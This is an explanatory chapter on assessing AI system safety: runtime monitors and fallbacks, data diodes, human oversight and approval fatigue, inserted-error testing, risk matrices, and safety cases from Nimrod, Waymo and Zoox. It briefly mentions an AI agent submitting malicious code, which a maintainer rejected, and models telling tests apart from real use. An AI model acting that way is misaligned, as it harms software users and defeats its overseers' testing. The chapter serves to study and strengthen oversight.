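At the water works, the safe limit is five milligrams per litre, and the learned controller can raise the dose by 0.5 every five minutes, or 0.1 a minute. If a sensor next to the pump detects the rise immediately and the conventional controller needs ten minutes to take effect, the boundary is 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4. If the monitor instead uses the outlet sensor, which at night detects the rise an hour late, the boundary is 5 − 0.1 × 70 = −2, so no reading at the outlet would give enough warning.

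If treating muddy water after a storm takes a dose above four, this margin will make the conventional controller take over just when the learned one was supposed to be most useful. A boundary closer to the limit would avoid some of these handovers but leave less time to recover. The operator also has to maintain two controllers and needs a rule for when to hand control back, such as waiting for an hour of steady readings, so that control does not keep switching between them.

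The method works only if the simpler controller can recover from any state in which it takes over. At the water works, it must avoid too little chlorine as well as too much. A proof that the controller can do this relies on a model of the plant, and may not hold if the model has the wrong flow or delay. A driverless car may have no simple action, including stopping, that is always safe.

Runtime assurance is harder to apply to the benefits agent because no simple program can decide whether a claim is valid. A monitor can still enforce clear rules, such as a limit on payments or a ban on opening other claimants' files. When the agent is about to break one of these rules, the monitor can continue the payment and send the claim to a clerk. This limits the harm from a mistake but does not correct the decision.

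CISA and its partners similarly advise operators of industrial plants to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and to have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

### One-way data flows

If an AI system only analyses data, a plant can remove the path for commands altogether. A data diode does this by sending light down an optical fibre from the plant's side to the AI system's side, which has a receiver but no transmitter. An intruder who takes over the AI system therefore cannot send anything back through it. A firewall can also block return traffic, but it relies on software and settings that someone could get wrong.

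Most computers tell the sender when they have received a file, but they can't do this over a one-way link. The plant therefore has to send important data more than once, or include codes that let the receiver detect and repair errors. CISA and its partners recommend placing data in a staging area, where staff can audit it, before it moves to business networks.

At the water works, the controller could run inside the plant while the supplier receives copies of the chlorine readings through a data diode, a one-way link, and studies them for signs of trouble. But someone still has to bring in the supplier's controller updates. If an engineer carries one in on a memory stick, the diode offers no protection against malicious code in it. The works should check where each update came from and test it on separate equipment before installing it. The diode also cannot prevent harm if staff follow a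 bad recommendation from an outside AI system.

### Hazards that safeguards add

A safeguard can cause harm by acting when it should not. If the trip stops the chlorine pump because of a false reading, untreated water may enter the main. If it also closes the outlet valve, the storage tank may run dry. The operator can reduce false trips by using several sensors, but the effect depends on how many must read high to trigger a trip. Suppose each sensor misses one overdose in 100 and gives a false high reading on one day in 100, independently of the others.

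| The trip acts when | Overdoses missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reads high | 1 in 100 | 3 or 4 a year |
| Either of two sensors reads high | 1 in 10,000 | 7 a year |
| Both of two sensors read high | 1 in 50 | 1 in 27 years |
| At least two of three sensors read high | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 9 years |

Many plants use three sensors because this gives a good balance. The figures would be too optimistic if all three drew water from one pipe, because the same dirt could affect them all at once. The figures also leave out the pump and valve, which need their own tests.

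CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Staff may also switch off a trip that keeps interrupting their work. The works should therefore record every false trip and every period when the trip was off, and use these records to recalculate the overdose rate.

Testing a safeguard can introduce a hazard too. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight tested its disaster recovery plan over a weekend. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost almost $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. At the water works, someone could similarly leave the trip disconnected after a quarterly test. A warning light that stays on until someone reconnects the trip would help prevent this.

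Emergency measures can make matters worse if nobody has practised them. During the August 2012 failure, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers, so they began sending faulty orders too. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

A fallback can also stop working after years without use. The water works could run its conventional controller one day a month, including some nights and storms, to check its settings and keep staff in practice. The benefits office has to check whether it would have enough clerks if the agent were unavailable. Spending ten minutes on each of the year's 200,000 claims would take about 33,000 hours, the work of around 20 full-time clerks. If the office had kept only the four it needs to review the agent's flags, a backlog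 would quickly build up, and people with valid claims would wait longer for their money.

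## Checking whether human oversight works

Most safety plans rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes where a technical limit is impractical. An assessor should treat that person like any other safeguard and find out how often they fail. In the water works' layers of protection, for example, the one-in-ten rate at which staff miss alarms was an assumption.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs enough time to notice an error and stop it before it does harm. They need information that does not come from the system they are checking, such as a laboratory sample or a claimant's original letter. They also need the skill to judge the case and the authority to overrule the system without being penalized for delays.

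Errors must also be frequent enough to hold the supervisor's attention, but they become rarer as a system improves. The trial at the water works could not rule out a rate as high as 3.5 unsafe doses a year. Even at that rate, each of five operators sharing the shifts equally would see an unsafe dose about once every 17 months, after watching about 30,000 safe ones.

At the benefits office, about 85% of the agent's flags are wrong, so a clerk who checks flags will find mistakes every day. Of the 188,300 claims the agent passes, only about one in 940 is invalid. The same clerk could be good at checking flags and poor at checking passed claims.

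| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Stops an error before it takes effect | Approval becomes a habit | A clerk confirms each suspension |
| Watch and intervene | Works when actions are too frequent to approve | Attention drifts, and there may be only seconds to act | An operator watches the chlorine display |
| Review afterwards | Allows time to compare cases and find patterns | The harm may already have happened | A clerk checks a sample of passed claims |

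Reviewing actions afterwards works when the office can reverse them, but it cannot protect someone who has already drunk the water. Nobody could approve every chlorine dose, so the water works has to rely on people monitoring the system or on automatic limits.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. The standard review is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. It found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affects experts as well as novices, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice or training does not cure it.

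Wrong suggestions from an AI can make human reviewers much less accurate. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled experts about scans they would probably have rated correctly alone.

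Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

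Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

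An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. An assessor combining a person with an automated check should measure how many of the check's misses the person catches.

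The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers whose own code was at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which it has since made the default for many users. But habits outside the study suggest that fatigue is real. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

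Users do push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although some rejections may reflect the user's taste rather than errors in the plan. The benefits office could therefore ask a clerk for one decision on each suspension, with the evidence attached, instead of a separate approval each time the agent opens a document or searches tax records.

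### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

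| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification, discarding her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path |
| 1.2 | The software calculated that a crash was imminent, but held back braking for one second and gave no warning |
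| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the car began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The car travelled less than four metres between the alert and the impact. It needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 miles an hour, so nobody who waited for the alert could have prevented the crash.

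An operator watching the road could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. But the car's operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, which could have revealed phone use. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB notes that people become less likely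 to notice failures as they become rarer.

On paper, Uber's operator had the authority, the training and a clear view of the road. An assessor could have watched the recordings to check whether operators were paying attention. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

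### Skill loss

People who supervise a system may get worse at the work it does for them. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. Once introduced, the tool was on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without the tool, they found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

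The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but skill loss may not explain all of it. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. Even with the tool on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, compared with 28.4% in the earlier one. That difference may be chance, or it could be due to a change in patients or workload, or to doctors who had stopped searching for themselves.

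Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They argued that this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice without AI and separate checks of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors responded to these and other critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

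Later results are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped, though the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

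*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre, also found no decline in performance in examinations without AI. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the research team included developers of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

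The evidence is too mixed for an assessor to assume that skills will decline or that they will last. The benefits office could measure its clerks' skills by having them decide some claims each month without seeing the agent's output, then comparing their accuracy with earlier months.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that because the evidence suggests people often cannot, the policies create a false sense of security and help governments justify flawed systems. For example, managers at the benefits office could defend an agent whose flags are mostly wrong by saying that a clerk confirms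 every suspension, then blame the clerk for any mistake. Green also notes that overseers often have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

People do catch errors in some settings. In a Pennsylvania county, staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and a fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each case, including what the caller had told them. Similarly, the maintainer who refused malicious code from an AI agent during the UK AISI incident could inspect the code and had the power to reject it.

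These cases show that oversight can work when people have independent information and real authority, but they don't show that it will work at the benefits office. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. This is reasonable because an agency can usually collect the evidence cheaply. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions automation bias, but it does not specify what share of errors people must catch.

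### Testing with inserted errors

An assessor can measure oversight by inserting known errors into the normal work queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. At the benefits office, the assessor could create valid claims for invented people, attach a plausible but wrong flag to each, and mix these claims with real ones. The software must prevent these claims from affecting payments or real claimants. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text its testers saw, so a dangerous command would not run even if a tester approved it.

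Suppose the office inserts 100 wrongly flagged claims over a year and clerks catch 60. Their review then removes 60% of the risk of wrongful suspension, even if the safety case assumed 90%.

| Share of wrong flags caught | Valid claims suspended, out of 9,900 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in the earlier estimate | 495 |
| 90%, assumed | 990 |
| 60%, measured | 3,960 |

The office should also use the measured catch rate of 60% in any layers-of-protection calculation, which means assuming that review fails four times in ten. With only 100 inserted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so a cautious assessor would use 50%.

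The inserted errors also have to resemble real ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 are easy to spot and clerks catch 54 of them, while they catch only six of the 40 difficult ones. If 80% of real errors are difficult, clerks will catch just 30% of real errors:

0.2 × 54/60 + 0.8 × 6/40 = 0.30

The assessor should base the test on past mistakes and report results for easy and difficult errors separately. The test should also include correct flags, because a clerk who rejected every flag would catch every error but let through every invalid claim.

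Inserting too many errors can make reviewers unusually alert. A hundred wrong flags among 11,700 a year would hardly be noticeable. But a random sample of 1,883 passed claims contains only about two invalid ones, and adding 100 more would make errors about 50 times as common. The office would do better to add a few at a time over a longer period. It should tell clerks that tests take place, but not when. It should not punish individuals for missing an error, because clerks may then warn one another about the test claims.

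How quickly operators notice a fault matters as much as how often they notice it. At the water works, the assessor could show operators a frozen chlorine reading in a simulator during a night shift. If they notice the problem in eight of ten drills, but three of those times are too late to keep over-chlorinated water out of the main, the catch rate is five in ten. Drills near the end of a shift are especially useful, given how far the coding testers' performance fell during a session.

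A reviewer can also check the records for signs that oversight has become a formality. The benefits office planned half an hour for each flag, so an average of two minutes would suggest that clerks are not opening the documents. If overruling the agent requires a written explanation but agreeing with it takes one click, clerks have a reason to agree. Changes to the clerks' workload or screens can lower the catch rate even if the agent stays the same, so the office should repeat the test after any such change, as well as after changes to the agent.

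## Deciding whether to release the system

An assessment may produce a hundred findings, from a valve that sticks to clerks who approve too quickly. Whoever decides whether to release the system needs to know which findings matter most and whether the remaining risk is within the limit the team set at the start.

### Ranking the findings

Teams that use FMEA often score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three scores. Two findings at the water works might look like this:

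| Finding | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller holds a dangerous dose overnight | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| The controller adds slightly too much chlorine, and customers complain about the taste | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The two failures' scores multiply to the same product, although an overdose could put people in hospital and the other failure would only annoy them. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 9 might mean a thousand times as much harm as a 3. Lowering the overdose's occurrence score from 2 to 1 would halve its product, whether overdoses had become half as likely or a hundred times less likely. It is safer to sort the findings by severity first and to require a decision on every one that could kill someone.

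Many teams use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix counts a hazard as frequent if it happens more than 50 times a century, and as severe if it makes more than 500 people ill each time. A hazard that happens 51 times a century and makes 501 people ill each time would be rated both frequent and severe. One that happens 50 times and makes 10,000 people ill each time would be rated severe but not frequent, although it causes almost 20 times as many illnesses.

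| Hazard | Times a century | People ill each time | People ill per century | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 400 | 14,000 | Low, because it is neither frequent nor severe |
| B | 15 | 600 | 9,000 | Medium, because it is severe |

Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern to be common because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events. They tested a matrix on 12 infections linked to blood transfusion in Canada. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but no infection rated "low" posed a greater risk than one rated "medium". The matrix ranked greater risks below smaller ones only when they added invented cases that fitted the same pattern.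 They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

The labels on a risk matrix can also mislead, because the axis is often numbered 1, 2, 3 even though each step represents a multiplication, such as five times more likely. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested 1,273 members of the British public with either these labels or 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. On questions comparing risks, people given the second set scored an average of 10.4 out of 18, compared with 7.6 for those given the first.

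People who defend matrices value them mainly as an aid to discussion. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, they give managers a quick view of the most significant issues. If an engineer and a night operator put the same hazard in different cells, their disagreement is worth investigating. But a matrix is a poor basis for a release decision, because nobody can add its ratings together to get the total risk. Thirty hazards that each cause an overdose once in 100,000 years might all be rated low, yet together they would cause one about every 3,300 years, three times as often as the operator's limit allows.

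A range shows uncertainty better than a single cell in a risk matrix. If the estimates for the water works ran from one harmful overdose in 2,900 years to one in a million years, the limit of one in 10,000 years would fall inside that range, and the evidence would not establish whether the system met it. A matrix would probably show only "very unlikely, severe". For teams that keep a matrix, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a paper on the European Food Safety Authority's approach, recommends defining each rating unambiguously, preferably with numbers.

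### A safety case with a gap

A safety case connects these findings to the decision. It consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires the case to apply to a specific use in a specific environment, so a case for one waterworks would not cover another with a larger tank.

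Here is the part of the water works' case that deals with overdoses:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller gives at most 3.5 unsafe doses a year | Rule of three, at 95% confidence | 90,000 trial decisions, none unsafe | Supported, but the trial included few storms |
| The safeguards stop all but one unsafe dose in 10,000 | The dose limit, staff and trip fail independently, so their failure rates multiply | Separate equipment, yearly trip tests and an assumed rate for staff | Partly supported |
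| Harmful overdoses occur at most once in 10,000 years | 3.5 ÷ 10,000 a year is one in about 2,900 years | The two claims above | Not met |

A full case would also cover underdosing, attacks and loss of power. The last row is the most useful part of this case because it shows the operator what is missing. Writing "three layers of protection reduce the risk of overdose to a tolerable level" instead would have sounded better but hidden the gap.

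The operator could close the gap by adding protection. Testing the trip every three months instead of every year would cut the calculated rate to one overdose in about 11,400 years.

It could also restrict the system's use, for example by letting the learned controller only suggest doses while the conventional controller sets them. The Ministry of Defence advises anyone who releases a system with restrictions to consider how users will learn about them, who will enforce them and whether they create new hazards. For instance, a rule that staff must switch off the learned controller after a storm would give them an extra job when they are busiest.

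More evidence might be enough if the controller is safer than the trial could show. With the existing safeguards, the operator would need to show that the controller gives no more than one unsafe dose a year. By the rule of three, this would take 315,360 decisions without an unsafe dose, which means running the same software unchanged for three years.

Finally, the operator could decide not to release the system and keep the conventional controller. The Ministry of Defence treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case.

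### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published the method it uses to approve new software, vehicles and areas of operation. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers the vehicle, its sensors and its computers, and would include a broken sensor. The behavioural layer covers how the vehicle drives, and would include a badly judged turn. The operational layer covers the service around the vehicle, and would include a slow reply from remote staff.

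Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria for release, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the causes of hazards and reduced any risk above its target |
| Engineering | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
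| Engineering | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| Engineering | Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and approved each risk still above "very low", and resolved it on time |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds when other road users create a conflict, compared with a reference driver |
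| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Driving | Impeded progress | How often the car stops or slows improperly, or gets stranded |
| Driving | Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic rules |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
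| Driving | High-severity assessment | Whether tests cover the situations most likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Known and new problems | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug |
| Known and new problems | Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars in service can find new risks and lead to a suspension |

Waymo combines the results by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues think a fully numerical total is not yet achievable for a system with so many sources of harm. The person in charge of each method reports on the proposed release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation. It can approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage, or introducing the software gradually in each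 city.

No criterion automatically blocks a release, but single events have blocked releases. The board can therefore act on a danger that an average would hide, but under pressure it could also excuse a bad result. A test can also miss a fault even when the criterion is right. Waymo was already assessing compliance with traffic rules in 2025, when a software release led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

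### Zoox's total

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calculates total risk using a framework it published in August 2026. Engineers estimate the risk from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations, including mistakes by remote staff, and combine these into the expected number of miles per collision, injury and death. Before any safety-relevant change goes on the road, the combined estimates must meet a target based on human driving, adjusted for the speeds of the roads the cars use.

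Suppose the software would cause one injury every 2 million miles, the vehicle one every 20 million and operations one every 10 million. The rates add up:

1/2 + 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.65 injuries per million miles, or one every 1.5 million miles

If the target were 2 million miles per injury, each part would meet it alone, but the whole system would miss it. Adding up the risks prevents separate teams from each using the entire allowance.

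The total is only as accurate as the estimates in it. Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so the company relied more on simulation and analysis than on supervised driving. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox vice president Qi Hommes said that 3 million miles of real driving now give "quite a high confidence" in the predictions. That distance is enough to test a prediction about collisions but too short to test one about deaths. Even if nobody had died, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below one death per million miles, a limit about 90 times the American average that Kalra and Paddock used.

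The total leaves out hazards that nobody has thought of. Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis three weeks before publishing the framework, because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Zoox acknowledges that its main figure does not adequately cover rare emergencies, so it also requires the car to do at least as well as a human driver in a separate set of simulated emergencies. Both companies combine numbers with other checks, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to a single total.

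### What outsiders can check

These accounts come from the companies themselves and are not independent certification. Outsiders can compare the claims with crash reports and recalls, and could roughly reconstruct Zoox's human benchmark from the public data it names. They cannot check whether a release met its targets, because neither company publishes all of them. Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web points out that Zoox does not define "significantly" or give its fleet's current figure.

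UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, gives developers and reviewers a common set of topics that a safety case should address, but it does not set a threshold for acceptable risk. Its definition of "acceptable", quoted in a 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues, refers back to the overall risk determined in the safety case itself, so a company still has to choose and defend its own level. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry also has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

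An assessor with access to the full safety case can compare the developer's arguments with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, then judge the quality of the evidence separately. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes this approach. Separating the two steps is sensible because a well-organised argument can rest on poor tests.

### The Nimrod safety case

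People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has criticised safety cases for this reason, and the loss of a British military aircraft shows how badly the process can fail.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably touched a hot pipe. The plane's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

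Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. His executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The unfinished entries included the fire hazard from a hot pipe, which the Ministry of Defence's team later rated "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

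Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But the plane and its use had changed over that time. Engineers fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air only in about 1989, and the ageing planes were flying more missions by the early 2000s.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base did not help write the case, and few knew it existed. He still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the equipment is safe.

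There is also an argument for keeping safety cases as a regulatory tool. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that Britain's offshore safety cases, introduced after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, made operators take more responsibility for risk, and that detailed rules could not have kept up with new technology. The same argument applies to AI. But Sujan (2016) cites studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool, so regulators still need to check the safety cases they require.

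### Trying to prove the case wrong

The Ministry of Defence now advises trying to refute a safety case throughout the system's life. Suppose the water works has chosen to test its trip every three months, and a reviewer raises two objections based on earlier tests.

| Objection | Calculated overdose rate if it is correct |
|---|---|
| None | One in 11,400 years |
| Staff stopped only five in ten simulated overdoses in time, instead of nine | One in 2,300 years |
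| Successive trial decisions were so similar that the controller could give 67 unsafe doses a year | One in 600 years |
| Both of these | One in 120 years |

The extra trip tests seemed to close the gap only because nobody had challenged the figures for the controller and staff. The objection about the trial doesn't apply if the conventional controller sets the dose and rejects dangerous suggestions from the learned controller. With monthly trip tests, the rate would then be about one in 27,000 years, even if staff stopped only half of the overdoses.

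A safety case should list each objection, who raised it and how the team answered it. Unanswered objections should stay in the summary, where the person deciding will see them.

The reviewers' pay and promotion should not depend on the release going ahead. They need access to the original test records and the people who run the system, and they should report directly to whoever decides on the release. At Waymo, safety experts who did not develop or carry out the release methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This is better than having developers assess their own work, but the reviewers all work for the company. Hiring outsiders is not enough either, as QinetiQ's role showed. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. At the water works,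 a reviewer could go and watch someone test the trip.

The team should also decide in advance which results would stop the release. The water works might refuse to proceed if chlorine exceeds five milligrams per litre in any simulated night, or if any hazard that could kill someone remains unassessed. Enforcing the second condition would have stopped the Nimrod sign-off. The benefits office might require clerks to catch at least 80% of inserted errors. It should also set conditions for a limited live trial, because *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

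### Who should sign

The person who signs off on the release should have the power to refuse it and should answer for any harm. At the water works, this could be the director responsible for water quality, but not a project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. The manager who will run the plant should sign too.

Each signature needs a stated meaning. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes between agreeing that a report fairly represents the situation, endorsing it as meeting policy, and authorising it, which means accepting responsibility. An engineer who checked only the chlorine pump can then sign for that check without appearing to approve the whole system. Anyone who rejects independent advice must explain why in writing, with evidence. If people keep raising the same concern, it goes to someone more senior.

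Before signing, the person responsible should read the summary, the complete list of unresolved hazards and the reviewers' objections in their original wording. A slide presentation is not a substitute for these documents. The signatory also needs to know which assumptions the result depends on and which safeguards the team rejected. A reviewer can check this preparation by asking the signatory to name the largest remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable, which they should be able to do without calling the project team.

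Dates often show whether the decision came before the assessment. A planned launch date is normal, but an approval signed before the final test results are in is a warning sign. Others are a target that changed after a failed test, hazards that moved from "open" to "tolerable" in the last week without new evidence, and a reviewer who received hundreds of pages the day before the meeting. Reviewers should also look for commitments that are hard to reverse. For example, if the benefits office has already dismissed the clerks who would take over from the agent, it will find it very hard to refuse release, whatever the safety case shows.

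## Monitoring, incidents and changes after release

A release decision depends on assumptions that can stop being true. The water works assumed that future storms would resemble those in its records, and the benefits office assumed that about 1% of claims would be invalid. Operators monitor a system to find out when an assumption has failed, preferably before the failure harms anyone.

### What to watch

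Changes in a system's inputs usually give the earliest warning of a problem, while actual harm is the latest sign and the hardest to dispute. The system's outputs, the number of times a safeguard acts, complaints, and decisions that are later reversed fall between the two. Each measure should test a particular assumption in the safety case. The operator should agree the threshold and the response for each measure before release, because busy staff can otherwise find a reason to excuse every bad week.

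| Measure | Assumption before release | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: muddiness of the river | No worse than in the plant's records | Any reading above the highest on record | The conventional controller takes over |
| Output: share of claims flagged | 5.85% | A week below 4.7% or above 7.0% | The team leader rechecks 50 flags within two days |
| Safeguard: the dose limit blocks an unsafe dose | At most 3.5 times a year | Three times in a month | Staff switch off the learned controller and investigate |
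| Complaints: calls about the taste of chlorine | Chlorine stays close to its target | Five calls from one district in a day | Staff sample the water there |
| Reversals: successful appeals against suspension | Clerks catch 95% of wrong flags, so about 15 appeals a month succeed | More than 26 in a month | A senior clerk reviews that month's suspensions |
| Harm: illness from chlorine | None | One confirmed case | Staff close the outlet valve and start the incident procedure |

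If the dose limit acts an average of 3.5 times a year, it will act three times in the same month by chance only about once in 300 months. Each blocked dose is a failure of the controller, although staff may take it as proof that the safeguards work. Counting these failures lets the operator estimate their rate, which the ten-month trial could only bound.

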